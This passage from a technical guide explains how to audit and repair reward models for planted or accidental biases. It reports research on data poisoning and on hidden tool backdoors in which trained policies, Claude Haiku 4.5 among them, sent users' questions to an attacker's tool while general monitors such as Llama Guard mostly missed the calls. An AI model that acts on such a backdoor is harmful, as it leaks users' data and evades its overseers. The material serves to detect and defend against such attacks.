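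However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that other studies have found influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effects of reweighting or removing language models' training data. Adding up the scores by supplier, annotator and upload date should be more reliable than relying on any single pair's score. If a supplier contributed 3% of the data but 400 of the 1,000 most influential pairs, its share of those pairs is about 13 times what chance would give.

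The strongest evidence comes from retraining the reward model without the suspect source. The auditor also needs a control model, trained after removing the same number of random pairs from other sources, because any change to the data shifts the scores. Suppose the airline bonus varies by 0.1 standard deviations from one training run to the next. With three runs without the suspect source and three control runs, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.08. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 would then be far too large to explain by variation between runs, though a fall of 0.1 could easily be due to it.

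If the anomaly remains after the suspected source is removed, it may come from another source that the auditor missed or from the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues traced some reward-model preferences to pretraining. If the anomaly disappears, the source caused it, but that doesn't prove intent. Honest annotators who share a liking for one airline would produce the same pattern in the scores. Evidence of tampering is more likely to come from the preference pairs, such as near-identical wording submitted from several accounts.

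Finally, the auditor compares the retrained model with the reference again, running all the checks, not only those on the slice that raised the alarm. Removing a source can weaken the model elsewhere, especially if that source supplied most of the honest data on a topic.

### Delaying, repairing or proceeding

A delay usually costs much less than a ruined training run. Xiaomi gave a figure of $2.6 million for its larger model. If repeating a run would cost that much and a week's delay would cost $100,000, waiting saves money on average when it has more than about a 4% chance of preventing a repeat. Counting any harm to users would strengthen the case for waiting. Proceeding makes sense when the anomaly does not reappear on fresh responses, or when it is small, harmless and easy to monitor.

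The developer should repair a harmful bias even if it turns out to be accidental. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward whatever scores well, however the bias arose, as OpenAI's goblins showed. A reward model that gave higher scores to invented details would make a policy less truthful whether an attacker or a careless annotator had caused the bias.

The cause affects the choice of repair. If someone tampered with the data, correcting only the preference that the auditor found isn't enough, because the same source may also have planted a trigger that the auditor hasn't found. Dropping the source and retraining is safer.

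For an accidental bias, the developer can train the reward model further on pairs that contradict it. He et al. kept the preferred response in each pair and rewrote the rejected one to include a superficial feature that the model rewarded, such as padding or overconfident wording. This raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a benchmark of such weaknesses from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of general preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from additional training rather than from the targeted pairs. On a second benchmark, the targeted pairs raised the score by 5.5 points and the general data by only 1.1.

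Another option is to edit the reward model's final layer, which multiplies its internal activity by a vector of weights, w. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, reduce the part of that vector that responds to an attribute such as length:

w′ = w − λ · (w · C / C · C) · C

C is the direction in which the internal activity changes with the attribute, and λ sets the strength of the edit. Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 6.9 to 18.0 points. The attributes come from a list prepared in advance, so the method would miss a planted preference for a company unless the developer added it to the list.

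Some biases have no simple direction that an edit can remove. Fein and colleagues used a similar method to reduce biases related to length, uncertainty and answer position, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within one percentage point of its original 70.1%. For sycophancy, reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had some other drawback.

A repair can also push the policy towards a different bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long responses. The responses became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

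Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated only on the audit set can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. They recommend testing the repaired reward model with at least two policies. The developer can train the policies or have the reward model pick the best of several responses, then measure changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. Picking the best responses is a sensible first test because it takes far less time than training.

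### What to log once training starts

During reinforcement learning, the developer should keep measuring those properties and how often the policy's responses contain any feature that raised an alarm. Residuals against the reference model are worth recalculating on the policy's current responses. Saving the responses and each component of their reward lets the developer trace problems noticed later.

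The log should also include the average advantage of responses that contain a flagged feature, meaning how far their reward is above or below their group's average. In the experiments on hidden backdoors by Lai and colleagues, this advantage appeared before the behaviour became common, so logging it would have given more warning than logging the behaviour alone. Their Qwen3-8B policy never called the attacker's tool in the first 144 training steps, but did so in nearly every response by step 300.

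Repeated measurements raise the problem of multiple tests again. Checking one property at the 5% level at every step of a 600-step run would give about 30 false alarms. Pooling the responses from every 50 steps reduces the number of checks to 12, and a Bonferroni correction then sets the level for each at about 0.004.

A clean reward model doesn't rule out a backdoor already in the policy. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the reward correctly favoured the tool's correct answers, so an audit of the reward would have found no fault. In one version, the tool also told the policy to recommend a brand of 3D printer. Mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68% on 103 new questions about printers, and the preference persisted even when the policy didn't call the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendation but still learned to send users' questions to the attacker.

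General-purpose monitoring was poor at detecting the tool calls. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled responses, none of which contained a call to the tool. A language model that reviewed responses for suspicious behaviour flagged 22, one of which was a real case. Lai and colleagues expect that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably catch them. The developer should therefore log every tool call and network address, and test the policy for backdoors separately from the reward model.
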